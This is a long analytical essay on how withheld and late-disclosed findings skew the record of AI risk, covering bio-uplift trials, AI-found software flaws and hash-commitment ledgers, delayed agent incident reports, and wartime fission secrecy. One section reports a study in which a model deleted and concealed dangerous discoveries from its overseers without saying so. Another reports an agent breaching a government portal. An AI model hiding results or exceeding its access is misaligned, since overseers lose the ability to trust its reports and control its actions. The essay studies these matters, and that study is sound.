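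Avoiding the most realistic experiments because they are dangerous to run could skew the record even if researchers publish everything they find. Most published studies would then test only safer approximations of the dangerous work. These studies could overstate or understate the risk. Written tests may exaggerate what a novice could do in a laboratory, while a simplified laboratory task may miss the help that AI gives with choosing a method or obtaining materials.

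### What the companies reported

The American research institute RAND and three AI companies have also said that they ran trials with human participants. In most of the trials with published results, participants wrote plans or procedures, and experts then marked them.

| Who ran the trial | Participants | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | No significant difference |
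| OpenAI, on GPT-4, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Small gains, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, on Claude 3, 2024 | Not stated | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Biologists at doctoral level | Experts did 1.97 times as well with AI as with the internet alone |
| Meta, on Llama 4, 2025 | Novices, number not stated | No results |
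| Anthropic, on Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 biologists at doctoral level | Average score 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, a significant difference |

The 2024 trials are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's participants used public models, which often refused to answer, whereas OpenAI gave its participants a research version with weaker safeguards. In OpenAI's trial, AI raised experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the pattern suggested that people who already knew some biology got more from the model.

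Anthropic's later results are evidence against the idea that companies simply suppress dangerous findings. A company set on hiding its systems' dangers would be unlikely to report that one of them raised experts' scores from 0.37 to 0.64. Publication also had a downside for Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues note that the notable help AI gave novices in the company's weapons-planning trials contributed to the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The least alarming result of the past two years came from Active Site, which doesn't sell AI models. If companies were suppressing findings that AI helps and independent researchers were not, the independent trials should show more alarming results.

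The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic mostly tested written work by experts, while Active Site tested laboratory work by novices. Anthropic may also be unusual because its reputation depends partly on warning about AI. A company has less reason to publish such a result if it would put off its customers.

The published trials also all report flaws in the plans participants produced. Anthropic reported in 2025 that even the best plan from its novice trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail, and in 2026 its reviewers judged that none of the experts' plans was fully workable. RAND found serious flaws as well. The public record would look the same whether no AI system had yet helped anyone produce a workable plan, or one had and its developer had followed the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers and published only a general level of risk. The publication of moderate results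 shows that companies don't hide everything, but it is much weaker evidence of what a company would do with an extreme result.

### The trials nobody can read

Meta's trial is the clearest gap, because the company disclosed that the trial took place but its report on Llama 4 gave neither the number of participants nor the outcome. Meta may have left these out because the result was dangerous or embarrassing, because it was in a hurry, or because the trial found no effect and nobody thought that worth writing up. The last explanation is plausible, since researchers in other fields leave most of their null results unpublished. But Meta had an unusually good reason to publish a reassuring result. Anyone can download and modify Llama 4, which makes it very hard to add safeguards later, and evidence that the model gave novices no help would have answered the obvious criticism. On balance, the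 omission is slightly worrying, but it is far from proof that the trial found something bad.

The public evidence also lacks a laboratory trial with experts. The trials with experts all took place on paper, and only novices have taken part in the laboratory trials. Laboratory trials with experts matter most because experts probably need less help than novices to become dangerous. They can tell when a model is wrong and can ask it better questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence from laboratory tasks mixed and says that the amount of help may depend on how much the user already knows.

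This is largely because such trials are hard to run. The trial's co-author writes for METR that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that dangerous research needs more careful supervision. Money is less of an obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions, but it took four people more than a year. The co-author thinks there is a shortage of staff who can organise such trials well.

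Even so, danger could explain the lack of public results from realistic trials with experts in two ways. Researchers may decide not to run such a trial because it would amount to practising for an attack, in which case there is no result to withhold. Or a government or company may have run one in secret. The public evidence can't rule that out, and the owners of a secret trial with experts would probably be less willing to publish its results than those of any other study. A lawmaker who hears that "no laboratory trial has shown AI helping experts" should therefore ask whether any laboratory has run one.

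Trials are also out of date by the time they are published. Developers released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating those results as an estimate of the worst that current systems could do. Participants used general chatbots, and by the time the paper came out there were specialised systems that made fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. If models keep improving, slow trials will tend to understate the current danger even if nobody withholds anything. The co-author suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release, and Active Site has said it intends to repeat its own trial.

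### Why an average would mislead

The results of the several published trials are hard to combine into a single estimate of how much AI helps, because they measure different things. Active Site counted people who finished a laboratory sequence, Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, and OpenAI gave marks out of ten. Some participants had models with their safeguards removed, while others spent much of their time trying to get past refusals. The models also span about two years of rapid progress.

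The Active Site trial's main result is an odds ratio of 0.78, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 4.16. The difference between the two results is more useful than their average, because it suggests that in mid-2025 AI could give novices knowledge much more easily than skill. The average, calculated as a geometric mean, is 1.8, which describes neither written answers nor laboratory work and would rise or fall with the number of trials of each type that researchers happened to run.

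Pooling the trials would also make the usual checks for missing studies unreliable. The largest trial found the least help and several small ones found more, so a funnel plot of the results would be lopsided. Small trials that found little help may be missing, but the same shape could also arise with no trials missing, because most of the small trials used written tasks and the largest took place in a laboratory.

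If several teams repeated one design, with the same tasks and the same measure of success, their results could be combined. Active Site's trial could serve as the model, since it has established how novices do without AI. If a later trial found that AI raised success rates by 15 percentage points, readers could compare that increase with the success rate of novices working without AI.

### Reading safety from the open literature in 2024

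*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence before most of these trials appeared. It considered whether chatbots might make it easier to find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised tools trained on biological data might help design something harmful. It concluded that the available studies did not suggest that the AI models of the time posed an immediate risk. Its 13 authors came from universities, a research institute and two AI companies, Cohere and Mistral.

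Much of their argument was about biology, and an unpublished chatbot trial would not have changed it much. They pointed out that information is only an early step, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. They also noted that specialised tools performed poorly outside the problems scientists had built them for.

Their claim that chatbots gave planners no meaningful advantage over the internet did depend on the missing studies. They found three trials that made the comparison, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. They summarised all three as finding no significant increase in risk, although their own table lists the significance of Anthropic's "minor uplift" as unclear. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three, so the trials weren't fully independent. A reader can generalise from these trials to AI as a whole only by assuming either that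 no other trials existed or that the unpublished ones had similar results. By the reversed fail-safe calculation, two hidden trials with Z scores of 2 would have been enough to overturn three that found no effect.

Peppin and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was thin. They criticised the small samples and missing methods, and wrote that dismissing the possibility of future risk would be irresponsible. But they introduced their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a standard that is harder to defend. It is sensible when anyone who finds such evidence will rush to publish it, but in a field where people may withhold it, the standard favours whoever says there is no danger, whether or not they are right.

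Later trials have supported part of the argument. Active Site's results fit the view that information does not easily turn into laboratory skill. The claim about planning has not held up well, since Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices on written problems and Anthropic found significant gains for experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) said the company was treating all three models in its new family, including the cheapest, as having High capability in biological and chemical risk. Peppin and colleagues had advised focusing on models built for biology, but these three are general-purpose models.

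The 2024 conclusion may still have been right about the models of 2024. The later trials tested newer systems, and the simplest explanation for their different results is that AI got better. Showing that withheld evidence misled Peppin and colleagues would require an unpublished trial from that period that found a large effect, and none has become public. The paper's weakness is that its readers could not know how many such trials there were.

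### When the researcher is an AI agent

The people in charge of these trials all knew the results. That may change, because AI agents now do their own research and write the reports that people read. An agent that finds something dangerous could leave it out of its report.

Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, used a staged scenario to test what AI agents choose to report. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had made and verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation in a single message. They also told it that these reports often leaked to the military. Each model had one main finding and two or three others from the same field, which was mathematics, biology or physics. The researchers tried eight main findings in each field, five of which had both harmful and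 beneficial uses. They never told the model that a finding was dangerous, so it had to work that out itself.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 percent of its reports. In 57 percent of episodes it also deleted the result. In one of these, it had supposedly found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the world's encryption. It deleted the only copy of the proof, read through the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. In another episode it reported the factoring result and recommended giving it the highest priority. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and when they did, they always said so in the report.

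An organisation can count the cases where an agent reports deleting a result, but when an agent omits a result without saying so, its report looks the same as one from an agent that found nothing. If the 93 and 57 percent cover the same episodes, GPT-5.6 kept the file but left the result out of its report in about 36 percent of them, and someone who checked the files could still have found it.

The experiment shows that a widely used model can, without being told to, recognise a hazardous finding and conceal it from the people it works for. It can't show how often this happens in real research. The models only read that they had made the discoveries, and they may have treated the situation as a test or a piece of fiction. Being told that no human could find the result in a lifetime gives an agent a strong reason to think that deleting it would work, and the warning about leaks gives it a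 reason to delete it. A real agent might also be able to raise its concerns privately with a supervisor, and would usually work on systems that keep backups. The 93 percent therefore measures what GPT-5.6 does under pressure to hide something, and it would be a mistake to apply it to ordinary work.

Even a much lower rate could matter, because an agent's omission can hide a result from the company itself. When a company withholds a result, somebody there knows it and can tell a regulator, show it to an independent evaluator or publish it years later. If an agent deletes the only copy and says nothing, the company knows no more about the result than the public does. An evaluator with full access to the company's reports would find nothing wrong and could honestly attest that the company had disclosed everything it knew.

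Human researchers differ in what they consider too dangerous to share, so some alarming results become public. Thousands of copies of one AI model, working in many laboratories at once, might all withhold results by nearly the same rule. That would bring the public record closer to a strict cutoff, which statistical methods cannot correct for. Laboratories that used different models would have different gaps in their results, so comparing them could reveal the problem if they were studying the same questions.

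Developers could keep a log of their agents' work that the agents cannot alter. Someone would have to search the log for results missing from the agents' reports. The log would also contain the dangerous findings in full, so the developer would have to guard it as carefully as the findings themselves.

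## Records of deployed systems: software flaws and incidents disclosed late

By convention, someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells its maintainers, gives them time to write a fix, and then publishes the details. Outsiders can then compare what they were first told with what was published later, which they can rarely do when a laboratory withholds a biological result. AI systems have greatly increased the number of flaws awaiting disclosure. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, including those it can't yet describe.

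### Judging a model by 1 percent of its findings

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all of them.

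Carlini and colleagues wrote that even the remaining 1 percent clearly showed a substantial leap in ability. But that 1 percent was not a random sample, because a flaw could generally be described in full only after someone had fixed it. Anthropic sent the most severe findings for human review first, which would make the flaws in the sample worse than average. Flaws in critical infrastructure, however, can take a long time to fix, which would keep some of the most damaging ones out of the sample.

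In an invented example, a model finds 10,000 flaws, of which 3,000 are serious. If maintainers have patched 2 percent of the serious flaws and 0.5 percent of the rest, readers see only the 95 patched flaws, and 63 percent of those are serious, about twice the true share. If serious flaws take longer to fix and the two rates are swapped, only 10 percent of the visible flaws are serious. A reader in April could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

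Some of the April evidence avoided this problem because it came from fixed tests, whose scores don't depend on which flaws maintainers have fixed. Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets. The scores still depend on Anthropic's choice of tests, and the Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences that a real attacker would face.

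### What the public count includes

Anthropic launched a public dashboard in May and has updated it a few times since. Anthropic's (2026) figures for 2 November cover only open-source software.

| Stage | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checking |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Findings that one of six security firms tried to reproduce |
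| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2 percent of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 sent directly, which may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers had answered |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes that Anthropic knows of |

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the 94.2 percent applies only to the 17 percent of candidates that the firms had reviewed. Those were not a random sample, since Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16 percent, if none of the unreviewed ones are, to 99 percent, if all of them are. It is probably well above 16 percent, but the firms' verdicts alone aren't enough to narrow the range.

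The figure is also based on a broad definition of "real". According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates of known flaws and genuine bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code.

A lack of review, rather than danger, is now the main reason the public can't read about these findings. Nobody had reviewed 31,590 of the candidates, and Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it did not have enough people to validate what its models found. Some unpublished findings are confirmed and dangerous, but many more are unchecked, so the backlog as a whole is not suppressed evidence of danger.

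### How a hash commitment works

Besides the totals, Anthropic keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Most show no details of the flaw, only a hash commitment, which is a short code computed from a secret document. The procedure has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes up the flaw in a standard format, including the project's name, the location of the faulty code and how to reproduce the problem.
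2. It runs the document through a public formula, SHA-3-512, which turns a text of any length into a code of 128 characters. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different code.
3. It publishes the code and keeps the document secret.
4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document. Anyone can run the same formula and check that the result matches the code.

The method works because nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the code, or to write a second document that produces the same code. Anthropic therefore can't quietly rewrite a finding after seeing how events turn out.

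Outsiders may be able to work out the contents of a short document from its code. If a laboratory committed only to a test score between 0 and 100, an outsider could compute the codes for all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the document before computing the code.

A matching code proves that a text existed by the time outsiders first saw the code, but not that it existed on the date the company gives. Anthropic takes the "date committed" in its ledger from its own records, and says this date can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the code. Because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, the gap could be weeks or months.

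The code also does not prove that the flaw is real or serious. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why, could prove more. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files behind their April commitments "could be empty". Their appendix listed 15 codes, while the post claimed thousands of severe flaws. Even if all 15 documents were exactly as described, they would be little evidence of the thousands.

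The codes also can't show that the list is complete. The FDA requires drug companies to register their trials, but no outsider requires Anthropic to commit to every finding, and more than 30,000 candidates have no entry in the ledger. A dishonest company could commit to a hundred findings and later reveal only the ten that made it look best. Anthropic limits this by never removing a code, so readers can count the entries it hasn't revealed. By November it had withdrawn 419 entries. If it withdraws one before revealing the details, readers see only the code, the date and the word "withdrawn".

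### Did the launch exaggerate the danger?

Several security specialists were skeptical of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. A critic noted in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the model's 244-page report gave no count of the unknown flaws the model had found. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. The most persistent critic has been Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. He wondered at the launch whether it was mostly marketing, and has since tracked what Anthropic has disclosed.

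VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues against the launch claims. By November, Garrity had found 442 entries attributable to Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. These made up about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and attackers were known to have used only two of them. Since September, the number of findings marked as fixed in the ledger had risen by 15, to 217, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000.

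The number of catalogued flaws is weaker evidence than it looks because it lags behind discovery. Soon after the launch, Garrity found only 40 entries possibly linked to Anthropic's researchers and one tied directly to Glasswing, according to a summary on daily.dev. Seven months later the total was 11 times as large, mostly because disclosure had begun to catch up. It still leaves out flaws that maintainers fixed without an announcement and, as Cornelißen notes, those that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

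The figure of 15 new fixes is also too low. Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patched flaws in November, up from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so by that measure maintainers had fixed another 208. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are only the findings marked "fixed" in the ledger. Garrity had complained about the mismatch in September, reasonably, since readers shouldn't need to reconcile two lists to learn how many flaws maintainers have repaired.

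The two known attacks are weak evidence of whether the flaws were dangerous. Attacks would be rare if the flaws were harmless, but also if dangerous flaws were kept secret until maintainers fixed them. One of the two attacks used a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let strangers read a site's database.

The critics have a stronger case about severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. They suggested that, if this held for the rest, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported less agreement. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers had confirmed 90.6 percent as real but only 62.4 percent as high or critical. Maintainers' ratings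 were lower still. Garrity calculated in September that, among findings both had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3 percent there.

The November dashboard appears to contradict this, but selection probably explains most of the difference. The dashboard compares Claude's ratings with the outside firms' ratings for 1,868 findings. Claude had rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms agreed that 1,373, or 96 percent, belonged in one of those categories. The May figure covers everything the reviewers had assessed, including false alarms. The November comparison covers only findings that reached the ledger, and Anthropic prioritises severe flaws when deciding what to report, so findings that the firms rejected or marked down were less likely to be included. Someone who saw only the November table would conclude that Claude almost never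 exaggerates. Even in this favourable sample, the firms agreed with only 56 percent of its "critical" ratings.

Maintainers' experience varies with how much checking happens before they receive a report. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, received five supposedly confirmed findings, but only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. In a later batch of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck, Stenberg's project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on nine. VulnCheck links that batch to a scanning service that Anthropic uses to send findings no person has reviewed. These results suggest that the rate for unreviewed findings could be far lower than the 94.2 percent for reviewed ones, though curl has had unusually thorough scrutiny and may have few serious flaws left.

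Outside evidence supports the claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance. Anthropic reported in its May update that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute said Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Flyingpenguin (2026) objected that other teams had reproduced the most prominent findings with cheaper, openly available models. How much this objection matters depends on what the teams told those models, because a flaw is much easier to find when its rough location is given.

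The later disclosures confirmed that the model had found many real flaws, including one in the security library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. They also showed that a large share of the flaws the model had rated severe were less serious. On severity, the later details were mostly milder than what readers already knew, because Anthropic had announced the alarming total at the start and withheld only the details that could have qualified it. If withholding for hazard had made the April record too reassuring, the later details should have been worse. This comparison leaves out the more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic said its partners had found in their own software, most of which outsiders can't examine.

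### Estimating how many flaws remain hidden

Anthropic's ledger can't include flaws that none of its models have found. Ecologists have a similar problem when estimating how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many of those turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the number of flaws in a piece of software.

Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and a second team, working separately, finds 150, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The first team has found 10 of the second team's 150, or one in fifteen. If it has found the same fraction of all the flaws, then its 200 are a fifteenth of the total:

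estimated total = 200 × 150 / 10 = 3,000

Together the two teams have found 340 different flaws out of an estimated 3,000, so about 2,660 remain hidden. A small overlap between their findings suggests that many flaws are still hidden, because if there were few in total, the teams would often find the same ones.

The estimate is rough even when the method's assumptions hold. With an expected overlap of 10 flaws, chance could easily produce an overlap of 5 to 18, which would put the estimated total between about 1,700 and 6,000.

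The method can fail much more badly if the teams look in the same places. Suppose there are 3,000 flaws, but 300 are easy to find. The first team finds 180 of the easy ones and 20 of the others, and the second finds 135 and 15. The lists are as long as before, but they now share about 81 flaws, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives an estimated total of about 370. Readers would think the teams had found most of the flaws, when they had missed about nine-tenths of them.

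This is a serious problem when AI models do the searching. Copies of one model probably notice and overlook similar things, and models from different companies may share blind spots because they learned from much of the same material. The overlap in their findings would then make the number of hidden flaws look too small. Dividing the work reduces the overlap and makes the number look too large. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of Mythos Preview a different file to examine so that the copies wouldn't keep finding the same flaw. If two teams split a program this way, they might share no findings, and the formula would give no usable estimate.

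False alarms also inflate the estimate. If half the findings on each list were mistakes, but all ten that appear on both lists were real, the corrected estimate would be 100 × 75 / 10 = 750, a quarter of the original figure.

Someone could easily put the wrong numbers from Anthropic's ledger into the formula. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates in November, and VulnCheck took the sudden increase as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's definitions don't support that reading, because a "duplicate" is a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own. A finding that matched an issue someone else already knew about can be marked "withdrawn". A better sign of outside rediscovery, though a much smaller number, is that maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed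 flaws before Anthropic reported them, according to Garrity's September review.

Two studies from 2017, before AI could find hidden software flaws in large numbers, measured how often people rediscovered them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 attack tools based on flaws that were secret when the tools' makers acquired them. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year, and that a flaw and its attack tool lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and found that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

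The studies measured different things. The RAND figure misses anyone who rediscovered a flaw and kept it secret, while the second study covered popular programs that many people were searching at once, some for rewards. Both rates are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but gives no rate. For flaws reported from January 2027, the company will publish the serious ones after 30 days instead of 90, and the rest after 45.

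More rediscovery also weakens the case for secrecy. Keeping a flaw secret protects people only while attackers don't know about it, so delaying disclosure for long makes less sense if another model is likely to find the same flaw within weeks.

### Incidents that came out months later

Companies also sometimes take months to disclose what their deployed AI systems have done. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one June incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. According to Information Age, the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

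Whatever the reason for the late disclosure, anyone who assessed the risk of AI agents in July would have lacked most of these cases. OpenAI may have withheld them because it considered them hazardous, but investigations, legal advice or embarrassment could also explain the delay.

Delaying disclosure and permanently omitting incidents can produce the same number of published incidents at first, but different numbers later. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a month from January. One publishes each incident after four months, while the other publishes a third of its incidents immediately and never discloses the rest. By the end of June, each has had 60 incidents and published 20. By the end of October, the first company has published all 60 of those incidents, while the second has still published only 20.

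The timing of the incidents can help readers tell the two companies apart. In June, the slow company's public record shows ten incidents for January, ten for February and none since, which looks like a sudden improvement. The selective company's record shows three or four for every month. So when a record has many earlier incidents and few recent ones, it may only be that the recent reports aren't out yet.

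The dates of OpenAI's 19 cases alone can't show whether misbehaviour peaked in May and June and then declined as the company fixed the causes, or whether later cases were not yet public in October. Readers also can't calculate a rate from the count, because they don't know how many tasks the agents carried out or how many other incidents OpenAI had recorded.

Delay hides a larger share of incidents when they are becoming more frequent. If the cumulative total doubles every four months, readers see half of the incidents to date when publication takes four months, and a quarter when it takes eight. They can still measure how fast the total is growing, but their figures are out of date by the length of the delay.

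If older records show how long disclosure usually takes, readers can correct for the delay, as epidemiologists do with recent case counts. If companies published a quarter of the incidents in those records within three months, a reader could multiply the number of known three-month-old incidents by four. But the records include only incidents that companies eventually published, so the estimate can't account for any that they never disclose. It will also be wrong if companies start disclosing incidents faster or slower, or take longer to disclose the worst ones.

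A similar problem affects the record of software flaws. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview, but they had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported. The average probably covered only patched flaws, which would leave out the slow cases and make the usual delay look too short.

Even a fixed deadline doesn't guarantee an end to delay. In November, Anthropic still hadn't published some serious flaws that were past its 90-day limit, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to those. Between September and November, Anthropic's models added 11,813 candidate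 flaws, while maintainers patched 208 flaws. If candidates keep arriving so much faster than people can handle them, many will stay unpublished indefinitely, even though nobody has decided to suppress them.

Readers of the ledger can at least see that many findings are still to come. In July, the public had no comparable way to know how many incidents OpenAI was still holding back. A company could publish a hash commitment for each incident report when it opens the file, which would reveal the number of cases but not their details. Readers would still have to trust that the company opened a file for every incident.

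## Historical cases: what happened when withheld results came out

If withholding makes AI look safer than it is, withheld findings should usually be more alarming than published ones. This is hard to check for AI because so few withheld findings have come out. Withheld findings have come out in some other fields, so historians and scientists can compare what outsiders believed with what insiders knew at the time.

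Three well-known cases, from nuclear physics, code-breaking and quantum computing, partly fit the prediction. A fourth, which concerns a bacterial toxin, contradicts it.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

At the end of 1938, scientists discovered that a uranium atom can split in two. If each split released neutrons that split other atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) dates the first concerted attempt to withhold results to the spring of 1939. Physicists' self-censorship wasn't fairly complete until more than a year later, and a French team published its measurements in the meantime. By the time researchers in California discovered plutonium in December 1940, physicists were used to withholding results. According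 to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the researchers submitted two letters to a journal, but the details did not appear until after the war.

The withheld work included a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactors physicists had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water. In April 1940 Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, and at Szilard's urging they kept the figure out of print. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, working for the German nuclear programme, measured more than twice as much absorption and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans relied on heavy water and never built a working reactor. Fermi's team started a graphite reactor in Chicago on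 2 December 1942.

In the popular account, Bothe made an experimental error and American secrecy kept the Germans from noticing it. Werner Heisenberg, the German programme's most famous physicist, blamed Bothe's experiment in a 1967 interview. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also says the Germans wrongly rejected graphite because of Bothe's results. If this account is right, withholding a single number may have helped decide the nuclear race.

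*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes most of this account. It reexamines the wartime reports and recalculates both sides' results with modern data. The figures below show how readily atoms absorb neutrons, in millibarns, so lower is better.

| Material | Wartime figure | Modern figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon, as estimated by Anderson and Fermi (1940) | 3.0 | 3.2 |
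| Pure carbon, as estimated by Bothe and Jensen (1941) | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (1942) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purest American graphite (1942) | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Bothe was badly wrong about pure carbon but right that the graphite available in Germany was impractical. It contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The corrected figure of 7.7 is just under 7.8, the upper limit a German theorist had calculated for a self-sustaining reaction. A reactor made from that graphite would have had to be impractically large. The Americans succeeded because they made graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke they found in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelworks were severely short of coke of any kind.

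German scientists discovered much of the mistake themselves. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the graphite Bothe had used. An army review in February 1942 accepted that the sample had been impure, but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

The secret American measurement was also less reliable than it looks. Park and colleagues think Anderson and Fermi got so close to the true value because of flaws in their experiment, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), a summary by EPJ H, the journal that published the study, adds that tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as much as Bothe.

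If Anderson and Fermi had published, Bothe would have had a strong hint that something in the graphite other than carbon was absorbing the neutrons. That might have saved the Germans a few months, but it wouldn't have given them purer coke. From January 1941 until at least 1944, they overestimated how much carbon absorbs. Bothe still put the figure at 6.4 in 1944, twice the true value. So the secrecy probably left outsiders with a wrong number for years but made little difference to what they built.

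### A sudden silence in the journals

Soviet scientists were also outsiders, and most underestimated the danger. In 1940 physicists in Kharkov proposed using uranium as an explosive. Leading Soviet scientists thought this couldn't be done under the conditions of the time, according to notes published by the Wilson Center, and in 1941 the government decided against a weapons programme.

Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov), a young physicist serving in the air force, reached the opposite conclusion without seeing any secret research. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how he tried to follow uranium research from the front and noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing their regular articles on it. He inferred that other countries had classified the work and were trying to build an atomic bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging that Soviet research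 resume.

Flyorov was right, and his reasoning was sound, though limited. As the theory of silence implies, a missing publication is informative when harmless causes would rarely produce the same gap. Flyorov knew roughly how many papers to expect because the journals had published so many, and then the papers suddenly stopped appearing.

But in wartime, researchers can stop publishing for ordinary reasons. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists were needed for other war work. An American who noticed that Soviet papers on uranium had stopped appearing, and applied Flyorov's reasoning, would have inferred a secret bomb project that did not yet exist. The inference is safer if the same researchers are still publishing on other subjects, or if papers have disappeared from one narrow field while neighbouring fields publish as usual.

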